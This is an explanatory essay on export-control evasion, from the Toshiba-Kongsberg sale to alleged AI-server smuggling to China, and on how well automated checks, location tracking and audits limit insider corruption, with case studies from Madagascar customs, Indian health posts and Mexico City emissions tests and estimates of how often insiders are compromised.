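Uneven propeller blades make a submarine easier to hear, because the water around them forms bubbles that collapse noisily. To cut smooth blades, a shipyard needs a large milling machine that can move its cutter in several directions, or axes, at once. In the early 1980s the United States and its allies coordinated their bans on sales to the Soviet bloc through CoCom, a committee in Paris. CoCom restricted machines that could control more than two axes at once.

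In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group Toshiba, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four nine-axis machines for about $17 million. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computers that controlled them. The machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad. Toshiba Machine described them on the licence application as two-axis lathes, which the rules allowed, and Kongsberg also misdescribed the controllers to the Norwegian authorities. Officials in Tokyo relied on the paperwork when they approved the sale, so nobody needed to bribe them, though an engineer who looked at one of the machines could have seen that it wasn't a lathe.

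Kazuo Kumagai exposed the deal in a letter to CoCom in December 1985. He had worked in Moscow for Wako Koeki, a small trading company that helped to arrange it, and had reportedly fallen out with his employer. Japan's trade ministry questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denial. Japanese police began a serious investigation only in 1987, after American officials pressed the matter with more evidence.

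By then the time limit for prosecuting the main exports had passed, so the charges concerned parts and software shipped later. In 1988 a Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, or about $16,000, less than a thousandth of the price of the machines. Two of its executives received suspended prison sentences. The American reaction did far more damage. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. A 1988 US law shut Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm out of the American market for three years and largely barred Toshiba itself from federal contracts for the same period.

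How much the sale helped the Soviet navy is still in dispute. Some American politicians claimed that it would cost $30 billion or more to regain the lost advantage in tracking submarines. But Soviet submarines had started getting quieter in the late 1970s, before the machines arrived. Norwegian police concluded in 1987 that firms in other Western countries had also sold the Soviets advanced machine tools. John Walker's spying had probably shown the Soviets how easily the US Navy could hear their submarines, which gave them a reason to make them quieter. Submarine noise also comes from pumps, gears and the reactor, not only the propeller. The machines probably helped the Soviets make good propellers faster, but the larger estimates depend on attributing nearly all the improvement to one sale.

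### A very good customer

The goods that now matter most are the graphics processing units (GPUs) that companies use to train and run AI systems. Nvidia designs the leading ones, and firms such as California-based Super Micro Computer build them into servers. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro with conspiring to divert its servers to China: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

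The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and Chang told executives of a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", to order servers as if for the firm's own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to Company-1, where a shipping firm allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. The department also alleges that Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China in about three weeks in April and May 2025.

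The size of the orders attracted attention inside Super Micro, and its compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits, according to a summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

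For an audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers, non-working replicas of machines that had already gone to China. They reused some of the dummies that December, when a Commerce Department officer came to inspect. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers on to the replicas. This could deceive an inspector who only counted boxes and read serial numbers. If the real servers had all gone, as prosecutors say, an inspector could have exposed the trick by switching on any one of the machines.

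Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, so the claims about them remain allegations (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says it was deceived and that its current senior leaders knew nothing of the scheme.

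Super Micro had an incentive not to look too closely at Company-1. Company-1 became one of its largest customers in 2024 and brought in $99.7 million in a single quarter, according to ServerNews' *Подрядчик Supermicro Тин-Вэй Сунь признался в контрабанде серверов с ИИ-чипами NVIDIA*, a report on Sun's plea. US authorities had also fined Super Micro about 20 years earlier over exports to Iran, and it set up an export-control programme before they formally brought charges. Prosecutors thought at the time that the fines would be enough to deter other companies, according to Fortune (2026).

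Other American cases are smaller, and most of the defendants are middlemen:

| Defendants | Goods | Alleged or admitted method | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Lui, owner of Earthmade Computer, California | Over $300 million of servers, 2023–2024 | Named false end users in Malaysia and Singapore | Charged September 2026, arrested 1 October |
| Alan Hao Hsu and his firm Hao Global, Texas | At least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, exported or intended for export | False shipping papers | Pleaded guilty, announced December 2025 |
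| Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond and two others, Florida case | 400 A100 chips exported, and further orders that investigators stopped | Bought through a front company called Janford Realtor | Charged November 2025 |
| Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English | Chips worth millions of dollars, sought from a Californian hardware company | Planned to ship through Thailand | Charged March 2026 |

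Raymond comes closest in this group to being an insider at a distributor, because he ran an Alabama company that sold Nvidia chips and allegedly supplied the others. In the Florida case, the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* names two American citizens and two Chinese nationals, all living in the United States. In the Thai case, the department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes defendants who still had to get the chips from a supplier.

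Prosecutors allege that Lui deceived server manufacturers by giving them papers that named users in countries such as Malaysia, then used freight companies to send the servers on to China, where the government was among the buyers (US Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). One purchase order, for about $7.6 million, covered 27 servers with H100 chips, and the packing list showed them going to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, according to the indictment, one of Lui's associates emailed a Malaysian government official to say that all 27 had gone to China.

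### From dollars to chips

Prosecutors mostly give dollar values, but Lui's purchase order allows a rough estimate of the number of chips. The order works out at about $281,000 a server, or $35,000 a chip if each server held the usual eight. At that price, the $510 million of Super Micro servers would have contained about 14,500 chips, and the full $2.5 billion about 71,000. The true figures are probably lower, because servers with the newer B200 chips cost more and prosecutors haven't said that every server Company-1 bought went to China.

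The most detailed public estimate for a whole year comes from a 2025 report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They had no direct count, so they combined press reports and other public information. In July 2025, the Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to estimate that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. At Lui's price, $1 billion would buy about 29,000 chips.

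If the charges are true, the bottom of Grunewald and Fist's range looks too low. Lui's $300 million would have bought about 8,500 chips over two years, not counting any from Company-1. The top is harder to test because reporters and prosecutors learn about the smugglers who advertise, quarrel or get caught, and anyone estimating the total has to guess at the rest. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips, but prosecutors allege that one of the largest known diversions took place within a few weeks of that remark.

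### Asking a chip where it is

One response is to have the chips help prove where they are. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond. If a trusted server in Kuala Lumpur sends a chip a request and gets the reply 10 milliseconds later, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 km away. A reply from a chip in Shenzhen, some 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, would take at least 25 milliseconds. A dishonest operator can delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away, but can't speed it up. The test works only if nobody can copy the secret key the chip uses to sign its reply, because a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur with a copy of the key could reply in the chip's place.

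Real networks are slower than this, so the circle has to be large. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so timing alone might not show which side a chip was on.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad or monitor the stock. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen reported in *UPDATE 6-US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (2026). Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach the bill to the annual defence act. The bill was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence act every year for more than half a century.

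The bill may end up requiring much less than electronic tracking of chips. The draft would also allow facility inspections or written assurances from companies, and location signals are the toughest option, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In March, the industry's trade association called the tracking mandates "potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, but never put that in writing.

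Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March mentions "periodic" audits and gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, worries that operators could move incriminating goods before a predictable visit. In the Super Micro case, operators allegedly brought in dummy machines before the auditors came. Surprise visits would make both tricks harder, but inspectors would still need to switch the machines on to rule out dummies.

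Nvidia has started tracking where its chips are without waiting for the law to require it. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026, three days before Huang testified to a Senate committee, the company said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to install its free Fleet Intelligence software. The software estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It already covers more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia also plans site inspections, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it has announced no penalties for operators that don't comply.

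A dishonest operator would still have several ways round this:

- **Going silent.** An operator can unplug a chip or remove the software. Nvidia would then know that the chip had stopped answering, but someone would have to decide whether it was broken or in China.
- **Using older chips.** The software runs on the operator's own server. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), only the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations have the cryptographic check that a chip is genuine. The H100 and H200, which feature in most of these prosecutions, belong to the earlier Hopper generation.
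- **Renting the chip out.** A chip can stay exactly where its papers place it while a Chinese company uses it over the internet. A Commerce Department rule of November 2026 restricts this, but a location check can't detect it.
- **Corrupting the checkers.** Nvidia runs the service that receives the data, so its staff become insiders too, and they work for the company that sells the chips.

(Hardware that refuses to run unless several parties agree would be a stronger measure than location checks, and raises its own questions about who holds the keys.)

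### Bribed, complicit or deceived

American prosecutors haven't accused a licensing official of taking a bribe in any of these cases. In the Toshiba case, the officials were deceived. In several of the chip cases, the defendants allegedly named a destination country that didn't require a licence, so there was no official to bribe. The lack of bribery charges is weak evidence that officials are honest, because a bribed official would issue a genuine licence, and an investigator looking for false papers would find nothing wrong with it.

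The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, raises more questions about officials. According to a New York Times report described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Commerce Department agents spent months investigating the company for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure, and in November 2026 it put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the commerce secretary's family influenced his decisions, but have published no finding that they did.

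The Times also reported that US intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Huang. Huang has acknowledged an affair with her. China's foreign ministry calls the espionage claim unfounded, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Lau and colleagues don't describe any shipment she obtained through him.

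Most of the chip cases seem to involve both a complicit firm and a deceived one. If the charges are right, Lui's company was complicit and the manufacturers who sold to him were deceived. Super Micro may have been both complicit and deceived, since a co-founder and a manager allegedly worked against their own compliance team. Super Micro also says its cooperation with the authorities in Taiwan led to the seizure of 50 servers that buyers had obtained by deception from an authorised reseller.

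A deceived seller needs better information about its customers, and inspectors who test the goods. Location checks help because they don't rely on the customer's word, but they help less against a complicit seller, who may ignore the warnings. To be deterred, a complicit firm needs to expect penalties larger than its profits. Toshiba Machine's $16,000 fine clearly did not exceed its profits. Staff at a complicit firm also need someone outside the company to whom they can safely report, as Kumagai did. If officials take bribes, a second official should have to approve each licence, and auditors should later re-examine a random sample. Super Micro's compliance team would have needed the power to keep its holds on shipments in place against the wishes of a founder who sat on the board, because none of these measures would have protected those holds.

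## Does automating a check remove corruption or move it?

To bribe an official, an importer has to know which official will handle the case, so many customs services use software to assign each import declaration to an inspector. Importers usually hire a broker to file the declaration. More than 100 customs agencies use the same program, ASYCUDA, which by default assigns declarations at random, allowing for how busy each inspector is. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the assignments were random at Toamasina, Madagascar's main port.

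Customs collects 48 per cent of Madagascar's tax revenue, and each of Toamasina's 16 or so inspectors oversees about 1.3 per cent of all the country's taxes. They earn around $11,000 a year, 21 times the national income per head, and keep 5 to 20 per cent of the fines they impose, which ought to make them hard to bribe. Yet in a 2017 survey of inspectors across the country, only 23 per cent thought their colleagues acted with integrity and only 6 per cent said unethical conduct was punished.

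### Pairs that met too often

Suppose an inspector handles 10 per cent of all declarations in a half-year, and one broker files 200. If the program assigns declarations regardless of who filed them, she should get about 20 of his. The probability of her getting more than 30 by chance is less than 1 per cent. If she gets 60, somebody has almost certainly steered work to her. Her share of his declarations is then 30 per cent instead of 10, an excess of 20 percentage points. The method compares this share with her share of all declarations, so working fast doesn't by itself produce an excess.

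Chalendard and colleagues made this comparison for every broker and inspector, using simulations to allow for the uncertainty in each inspector's normal share. From January 2015 to November 2017, 10 per cent of declarations went to an inspector who handled the broker's declarations significantly more often than expected by chance. A second method, which also adjusted for the day of the week and the type of goods, gave almost the same figure.

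This figure can overstate the share of declarations that somebody steered. In the example, all 60 declarations would count, although about 20 would have reached the inspector anyway. The method also misses any bribe that a broker paid to an inspector assigned by chance. If every inspector took bribes on the same terms, nobody would need to rig the assignment and the method would find nothing.

Unusual pairings could have an innocent cause, so the researchers looked at the goods and how inspectors handled them. When the excess was larger, the goods tended to carry higher tax rates and brokers declared lower prices for them than for similar imports. For every ten percentage points of excess, inspectors cleared declarations about four hours faster and were 2.8 percentage points less likely to record fraud, which they recorded in 8 per cent of declarations on average. Heavy workloads, filing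 at odd hours and long acquaintance didn't explain the pattern. There were no excess pairings among tax-exempt imports, where a broker gains little from a friendly inspector.

Nobody observed a bribe, but Chalendard and colleagues infer that brokers paid staff in the customs IT department, and perhaps the port manager, to get the inspector they wanted. The manager could override the program and reassign a declaration, for instance if an inspector was ill. He did so in only 6 per cent of cases. His reassignments made the pairings of brokers and inspectors more lopsided, but most of the bias was already in the program's first choice. An outside auditor noticed that somebody was using the system's administrator account several times a day, though such accounts are normally used a few times a year. The auditor also noted long queues outside the office of the head of IT, who would not normally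 deal with the public.

Without the excess pairings, these declarations would have brought in 26 per cent more tax, and the port as a whole 3 per cent more. The researchers call this a back-of-the-envelope estimate, based on exporting countries' reported prices for the value of the goods. Two inspectors accounted for 55 per cent of the losses in a typical half-year. They would have been hard to spot from their results, because the most corrupt inspectors collected more tax per declaration than their colleagues. They handled the most valuable cargo, which yielded more than an ordinary load even after a generous discount. Inspectors could earn bonuses for the revenue they raised, so the scheme may have helped some of them win one.

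### An outside draw and a hidden switch

After seeing an early version of the study, the head of Madagascar's customs service disciplined several inspectors and suspended the head of IT. He also handed the job of assigning inspectors to GasyNet, an outside company that already assessed risks for customs. GasyNet began assigning them with its own software on 18 November 2017, and the excess pairings almost vanished.

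Excess pairings of brokers and inspectors came back about four months later. The customs computers were supposed to notify GasyNet whenever a broker filed a declaration, but IT staff had worked out how to switch off this trigger for short periods. Declarations filed while it was off never entered the draw for inspectors. In total, 7.2 per cent of declarations bypassed GasyNet. Some must have come from brokers who happened to file while the trigger was off, but 36 per cent of these declarations ended up in excess pairings, often with inspectors the same brokers had favoured before.

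| | Before GasyNet | With GasyNet |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations in excess pairings (with GasyNet, only those withheld from the draw) | 10% | about 2.6% |
| Extra tax each would have yielded without the scheme | 26% ($2,962) | 130% ($11,223) |
| Extra tax for the whole port | 3% | 2.6% |

The number of suspect declarations fell by about three-quarters, but the estimated loss hardly changed. The figures are crude and the two periods aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the brokers and IT staff saved the new method for the cargo with the most tax to evade. This is displacement within a single office. Counting only rigged assignments would have made the reform look like a great success.

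GasyNet's draw worked for the declarations it received, which showed hardly any excess pairings except during a few months when some inspectors were on strike. The weak point had moved to the trigger that determined which declarations GasyNet received. (Rotterdam's digital release rights for containers likewise depend on whoever admits companies to the platform.) GasyNet found the bypass by checking its own list daily against the list of goods that had cleared customs. Better IT eventually stopped the bypass, and customs kept the outside draw.

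GasyNet's staff could presumably have sold assignments too, so the case doesn't show that contractors are more honest than civil servants. But a broker would then have had to corrupt a second organisation, and customs could still have run the same test for unusual pairings.

### Nurses with official excuses

In India, local and state governments have used machines against a milder abuse, health workers drawing a salary without turning up. In *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*, Banerjee, Glennerster and Duflo describe a trial in the Udaipur district of Rajasthan, where village health posts were closed 56 per cent of the time. Seva Mandir, a local charity, gave nurses a password-protected machine, locked in a case, that stamped the date and time. Each nurse had to stamp a register on the wall three times a day. If she missed more than half of the monitored days in a month, the government would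 dock her pay for her absences, and it would suspend her if she did it again.

The largest part of the trial covered posts with a single nurse. Seva Mandir monitored 33 of these posts, chosen at random, on Mondays and left 39 unmonitored for comparison. Researchers measured attendance by visiting unannounced rather than relying on the stamps. From May to October 2006, they found monitored nurses at work on 59 per cent of Mondays, against 30 per cent for the others. (The second figure is based on few visits, because researchers only began visiting unmonitored posts in September.) From November to the following June, the figure was 43 per cent in both groups.

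The machines recorded this decline as more "exempt days", not more absences. On exempt days, a nurse was supposedly doing surveys or vaccinations in the villages. Exempt days increased although official meetings had not become more common. The nurse's supervisors at a larger health centre were meant to verify her excuses, but they either supplied them or accepted whatever she wrote. They also refused to show the researchers their own lists.

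Some nurses also broke their machines, a few of which looked as if somebody had thrown them at a wall. A nurse with a broken machine didn't have to stamp until she got a replacement, and Seva Mandir couldn't give her one if she was always absent.

There is no suggestion that any nurse paid her supervisor. Banerjee and colleagues think the local health officials couldn't openly refuse a scheme their district head wanted, but the nurses were pressing them to get rid of it. Generous exemptions satisfied both. Every pay decision still followed the rules, so the district head had no grounds to discipline anyone.

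### Fingerprints without penalties

The state of Karnataka tried a more sophisticated version, installing fingerprint readers in 140 randomly chosen rural health centres out of 322 (Dhaliwal and Hanna 2017, *The devil is in the details*). Staff scanned a thumb when they arrived and left, and a mobile phone sent the data to the state capital every day. Surprise visits in 2011 and 2012 found nurses, pharmacists and laboratory technicians at work 18 per cent more often than those in the other centres, a rise of about 7 percentage points from 40 per cent. Attendance among doctors, who were present only 31 per cent of the time in the other centres, did not detectably change.

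Doctors could approve up to five days a month of work outside the centre, including their own. For anything beyond that they needed approval from a sub-district health officer, and these officers granted almost every request. The officers told the researchers they expected a doctor to turn up about 16 days a month.

The state never used the data to deduct leave from anyone. To do so, it had to send the employee a memo, wait for an explanation, and often get approval from two other departments. It also had reason to fear losing doctors, who could earn more in private practice. Both problems predated the fingerprint readers. The government later ended the programme.

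Even so, the machine had some effect without any penalties. Nurses said they had started catching earlier buses. Dhaliwal and Hanna suggest that being seen as delinquent mattered more to nurses than to doctors, whose superiors took their absence for granted.

Despite this gain, the monitoring may have harmed patients. Women who lived near the monitored centres paid more to give birth and knew less about the state benefits they were owed. Dhaliwal and Hanna suspect that some staff made up for their longer hours by overcharging patients or keeping benefits meant for them. If so, monitoring one abuse encouraged another that the fingerprint reader couldn't record. But it is hard to be sure, because more of these women also gave birth in large hospitals.

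### A clean car for a dirty one

Mexico City's emissions tests left technicians less room for judgement. Cars there have to pass a test twice a year, in which a computer reads the exhaust gases directly and nobody can type in a result. Around 2001 a World Bank note, *Emission Control*, ranked the programme among the most successful in any developing country and said it now operated well.

But a technician still types in the car's details. For a bribe, he can connect the computer to a clean "donor car" and enter the registration of a dirty one. The computer then records accurate readings from the clean car under the dirty car's registration.

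This kind of cheating leaves a pattern in the data. Three cars of very different ages and engine sizes, tested in a row, might plausibly give readings of 210, 45 and 130 for one pollutant. If they give 45, 46 and 45 instead, the technician has probably tested one car three times. Oliva (2012), in *Environmental Regulations and Corruption*, looked for such similarities between consecutive tests in the 2003 records of 1.6 million vehicles, and found them in 63 of the city's 80 centres.

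Oliva then used the centres with little sign of cheating to estimate how often cars of each type should pass. Higher pass rates at other centres pointed to bribery. In the version published in 2015, she estimates that 9.6 per cent of owners paid a bribe, typically about $20. A test cost $16, and every second retest was free, so many owners seem to have preferred a certain pass to another attempt. The share who paid could well be higher, because drivers of dirty cars may have avoided the honest centres, which would make her estimate of a fair pass rate too high.

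Each centre already had cameras showing the tests to the public, and government inspectors made surprise visits to check the equipment, which was probably fine. Some mechanics used to cheat by tampering with the engine. Signs of this became less common after the authorities added checks on other gases in 2002, but that change may have made donor cars more popular.

In June 2016, after the city's first air-quality alert in 13 years, the government announced new measures against corruption at the centres, according to *Mexico cracks down on capital's car pollution* (2016). Oliva's figures can't show whether the measures worked.

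### Cameras and payment cards

Seva Mandir had more success with the teachers in its own village schools, who were absent about 40 per cent of the time. According to Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, each teacher got a camera with a tamperproof date and time stamp, and took a picture with the pupils at the start and end of every school day. Pay depended on the number of days the camera recorded. Absence halved. Banerjee and colleagues describe this scheme as much more sustained than the one for nurses.

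The charity Seva Mandir ran both schemes, using similar machines. The main difference was probably that it employed the teachers, so it could pay them according to the photographs. It had to send its records on the nurses to government supervisors, who could excuse the absences.

The Indian state of Andhra Pradesh had a much larger success with biometric cards for pensioners and workers on its public-works scheme. Before the cards, workers had mostly collected their wages at the post office, and local officials could claim money in workers' names and keep some of it. With the cards, a bank's agent in the village checked the recipient's fingerprint and handed over the cash. The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar persuaded the state to introduce the cards in random order across an area with about 19 million people. After two years, theft from the public-works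 scheme was about 41 per cent lower where the cards had arrived.

The study measured theft as the gap between what the government paid out and what households said they received. Households got more while government spending stayed about the same, so officials don't seem to have made up for their losses by inventing more work. This is good evidence that theft didn't just move to another part of the scheme, though officials could still have found money elsewhere. Even in the areas with cards, only about half of payments used them.

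One likely reason this worked when the customs software didn't is that the person at the machine wanted it to work. A labourer whose wages are stolen loses money and may complain. In Toamasina, the broker and the inspector both gained from the corruption, as did the driver and the technician in Mexico City. When both sides gain, there is no victim present to report it, so somebody has to find it in the data. The cards also took the cash away from the officials who had been stealing it, whereas Karnataka left its supervisors in charge of exemptions.

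The same three economists later studied fingerprint checks for food rations in another Indian state, Jharkhand, and found that the checks alone did not measurably reduce theft. A fingerprint can prove that the right person came to the shop, but the shopkeeper can still give that person less grain than he records.

### Who decides when the machine has no answer?

Automation removes discretion when the machine gets its facts from someone who can't profit by changing them, receives every case, and produces results that take effect without anyone's approval. If one of these conditions fails, discretion passes to whoever supplies the facts, chooses the cases or acts on the results. These people may be less visible than the officials they replace. For example, a customs inspector signs the declaration, but an IT administrator can decide who inspects it without appearing in the file.

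The World Bank's *Five operational lessons from new research on corruption in customs*, by three of the Madagascar researchers, argues that cargo scanners help catch minor fraud but usually don't give inspectors enough reason to stay out of the most lucrative schemes.

The rule for missing records also matters. In Toamasina, a declaration that never reached GasyNet still got an inspector and could still clear customs. In Udaipur, a day with a broken machine didn't count as an absence. Both rules rewarded people for preventing the machine from making a record. The teachers had the opposite incentive, because they weren't paid for days without a photograph. Customs could create the same incentive by refusing to release goods that GasyNet hadn't assigned.

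Strict rules of this kind also hurt honest people. In Jharkhand, some families lost rations because they had not linked an identity number to their ration card. Andhra Pradesh avoided much of this by continuing to pay people who had no card, which left dishonest officials a way to avoid the check. An importer of fresh food would be hurt in a similar way if GasyNet's computers failed for a week, and the port would probably want someone with the power to release the food.

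## How often are insiders compromised?

If a port lets someone release perishable goods whenever the computers fail, a smuggler has a reason to bribe that person. Port managers would want to know how likely the bribe is to work. Official figures exist for a few kinds of staff, but the same number of corruption cases can make corruption look common or almost non-existent, depending on what the number is divided by.

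An officer at US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which staffs American border crossings, changed names and number-plate digits in its databases so that certain vehicles wouldn't set off alerts. CBP's *Report on Internal Investigations and Employee Accountability* for the 2022 fiscal year mentions 22 instances of this. The officer was one of CBP's 63,843 staff. CBP processes about 83 million private vehicles a year, so the 22 instances amount to fewer than one for every three million vehicles. But the safeguard had failed at that officer's crossing, and the smugglers may have needed only one attempt to recruit the officer.

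So there are at least four rates to keep apart: per insider per year, per guarded transaction, per facility over its life, and per attempt to recruit. Where each failure costs a little, as when an importer underpays tax, the rate per transaction is enough. Where one failure would be a disaster, a designer needs the rate per facility over its life. Nobody can observe that for a new facility, but it follows roughly from the rate per insider. If each of N insiders has a chance r of turning corrupt in a year, the chance that at least one does so in T years is 1 − (1 − r)^(N×T). With 20 insiders, 30 years and an r of 0.1 per cent, that is about 45 per cent. (This treats people as independent, which colluding colleagues are not.)

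The rate of compromise per attempt matters when an attacker has already picked the facility. An insider's yearly risk of being compromised is roughly the chance of being approached multiplied by the chance of then agreeing, and most employees in a large workforce are probably never approached. A low rate across the workforce therefore doesn't mean a low risk for the few people who hold something worth millions.

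### Known cases per employee

In 2012 GAO counted 144 current or former CBP employees arrested or indicted for corruption in fiscal years 2005 to 2012. Courts had convicted 125 of them by that October. The average was 18 arrests or indictments a year, or about 0.03 per cent of the 60,000 staff reported in KJZZ's *CBP Agents' Integrity Questioned* (2013). GAO described the arrests as less than 1 per cent of the workforce a year, which is true but very loose. The real rate is a little higher than 0.03 per cent, because the agency was smaller at the start of the period. AP reported that the Border Patrol, which is part of CBP, doubled to more than 20,000 agents in the seven years to 2011.

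In an audit quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *US Border Agents Arrested or Indicted for Corruption*, GAO classed 103 of the 144 cases as "mission-compromising", which covers offences such as drug smuggling and bribery. Counting only those cases lowers the rate to 0.02 per cent.

CBP's report for 2022 lists nine corruption arrests in fiscal 2021 and three in 2022. It defines corruption as illegal activity for personal gain that misuses the employee's position or breaks the laws CBP enforces. This is at least as broad as CBP's 2012 definition of "mission-compromising", which required both personal gain and a breach of those laws. The drop from nine to three is by itself weak evidence of a real decline, because a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in seven if the underlying rate had stayed the same.

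According to the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *Office of Internal Affairs Report for Fiscal Year 2024*, the bureau had 36,442 employees, and investigators upheld 16 allegations of bribery in disciplinary cases closed that year. They also upheld 85 allegations of bringing in contraband, but many of these did not involve smuggling for prisoners. One officer, for example, was suspended for 21 days after putting a bag with his own handgun in it through the X-ray machine at the entrance. The contraband allegations that involved a prisoner, which the bureau marks separately, are the better measure of how often staff are compromised.

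These figures count allegations, so the same person can appear more than once. One officer had marijuana in his trousers and had received more than $13,000 through a payment app from a prisoner's former girlfriend. His case involved both contraband and bribery, so adding the two categories counts him twice.

Britain's Ministry of Justice said in 2019 that over five years, 341 staff in the prison service of England and Wales had lost their jobs, been barred from prisons, been convicted, or received a police caution for corruption. The service then had roughly 50,000 staff, including probation workers.

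Espionage is much rarer. Of the 67 Americans in Herbig's count who began spying between 1990 and 2015, about 38 held a clearance at the time, or roughly 1.5 a year. The Director of National Intelligence reported about 4.2 million people with clearances or eligible for them in October 2015.

| Group | What the source counts | Cases a year | Staff | Rate a year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US border staff, 2005–2012 | Arrests or indictments for corruption | 18 | about 60,000 | 0.03% | GAO, KJZZ |
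| US border staff, 2021–2022 | Arrests for corruption | 6 | 63,843 | 0.009% | CBP |
| US federal prisons, cases closed in 2024 | Upheld allegations of bribery | 16 | 36,442 | 0.04% | Federal Bureau of Prisons |
| US federal prisons, cases opened in 2017–2018 | Upheld allegations of bribery, or of contraband involving a prisoner | 67 | 36,442 (in 2024) | 0.18% | Federal Bureau of Prisons |
| Prisons and probation, England and Wales, five years to 2019 | Dismissals, exclusions, convictions and cautions for corruption | 68 | about 50,000 | 0.14% | Ministry of Justice |
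| US clearance holders, 1990–2015 | People later known to have begun spying | 1.5 | about 4.2 million | 0.00004% | Herbig, Director of National Intelligence |

The sixfold gap between the figures for prison staff and border officers does not show that prison staff are six times as corrupt. An employer can uphold an allegation on much less evidence than a prosecutor needs for an indictment, so disciplinary counts are higher for the same behaviour. Prison officers also meet potential bribers every working day, which may account for some of the gap.

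Mixing definitions can create a false trend. Latin Times, citing figures obtained by Newsweek, reports that 211 CBP officers were under investigation in 2023–24, ten of them for alleged migrant smuggling. Comparing those ten with the three arrests in 2022 would make smuggling appear to have tripled, but the ten cases are accusations, and some may not be substantiated.

A rate can also be misleading when the number of staff has changed quickly. AP found that at least two dozen employees and contractors of Immigration and Customs Enforcement had been charged with crimes of all kinds since 2020. The agency then doubled to 22,000 employees in less than a year. Dividing by the new total would halve the apparent rate, although the recruits had had little time to commit crimes.

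The prison figures also allow a rough estimate per facility. There are about 120 federal prisons, according to GAO, so 16 upheld bribery allegations a year is 0.13 per prison. Over 20 years that comes to 2.7 per prison, and if the cases fell at random, about 93 per cent of prisons would have at least one. In practice cases cluster, so some prisons would have many and more than 7 per cent would have none. Even so, a rate of 0.04 per cent per employee could mean that nearly every prison eventually has a known bribery case.

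### Collections of people who got caught

Two large collections of cases show more about how insiders operate, though neither can show how common they are. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries. According to Professional Security's *Fraud red flags and losses* (2026), the typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone noticed it, and 43 per cent were discovered through tips, more than half of which came from employees. A third lasted less than six months and 5 per cent more than five years, according to Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends* (2026). The median loss was $40,000 for frauds caught within six months and $1.12 million for those that lasted more than five years.

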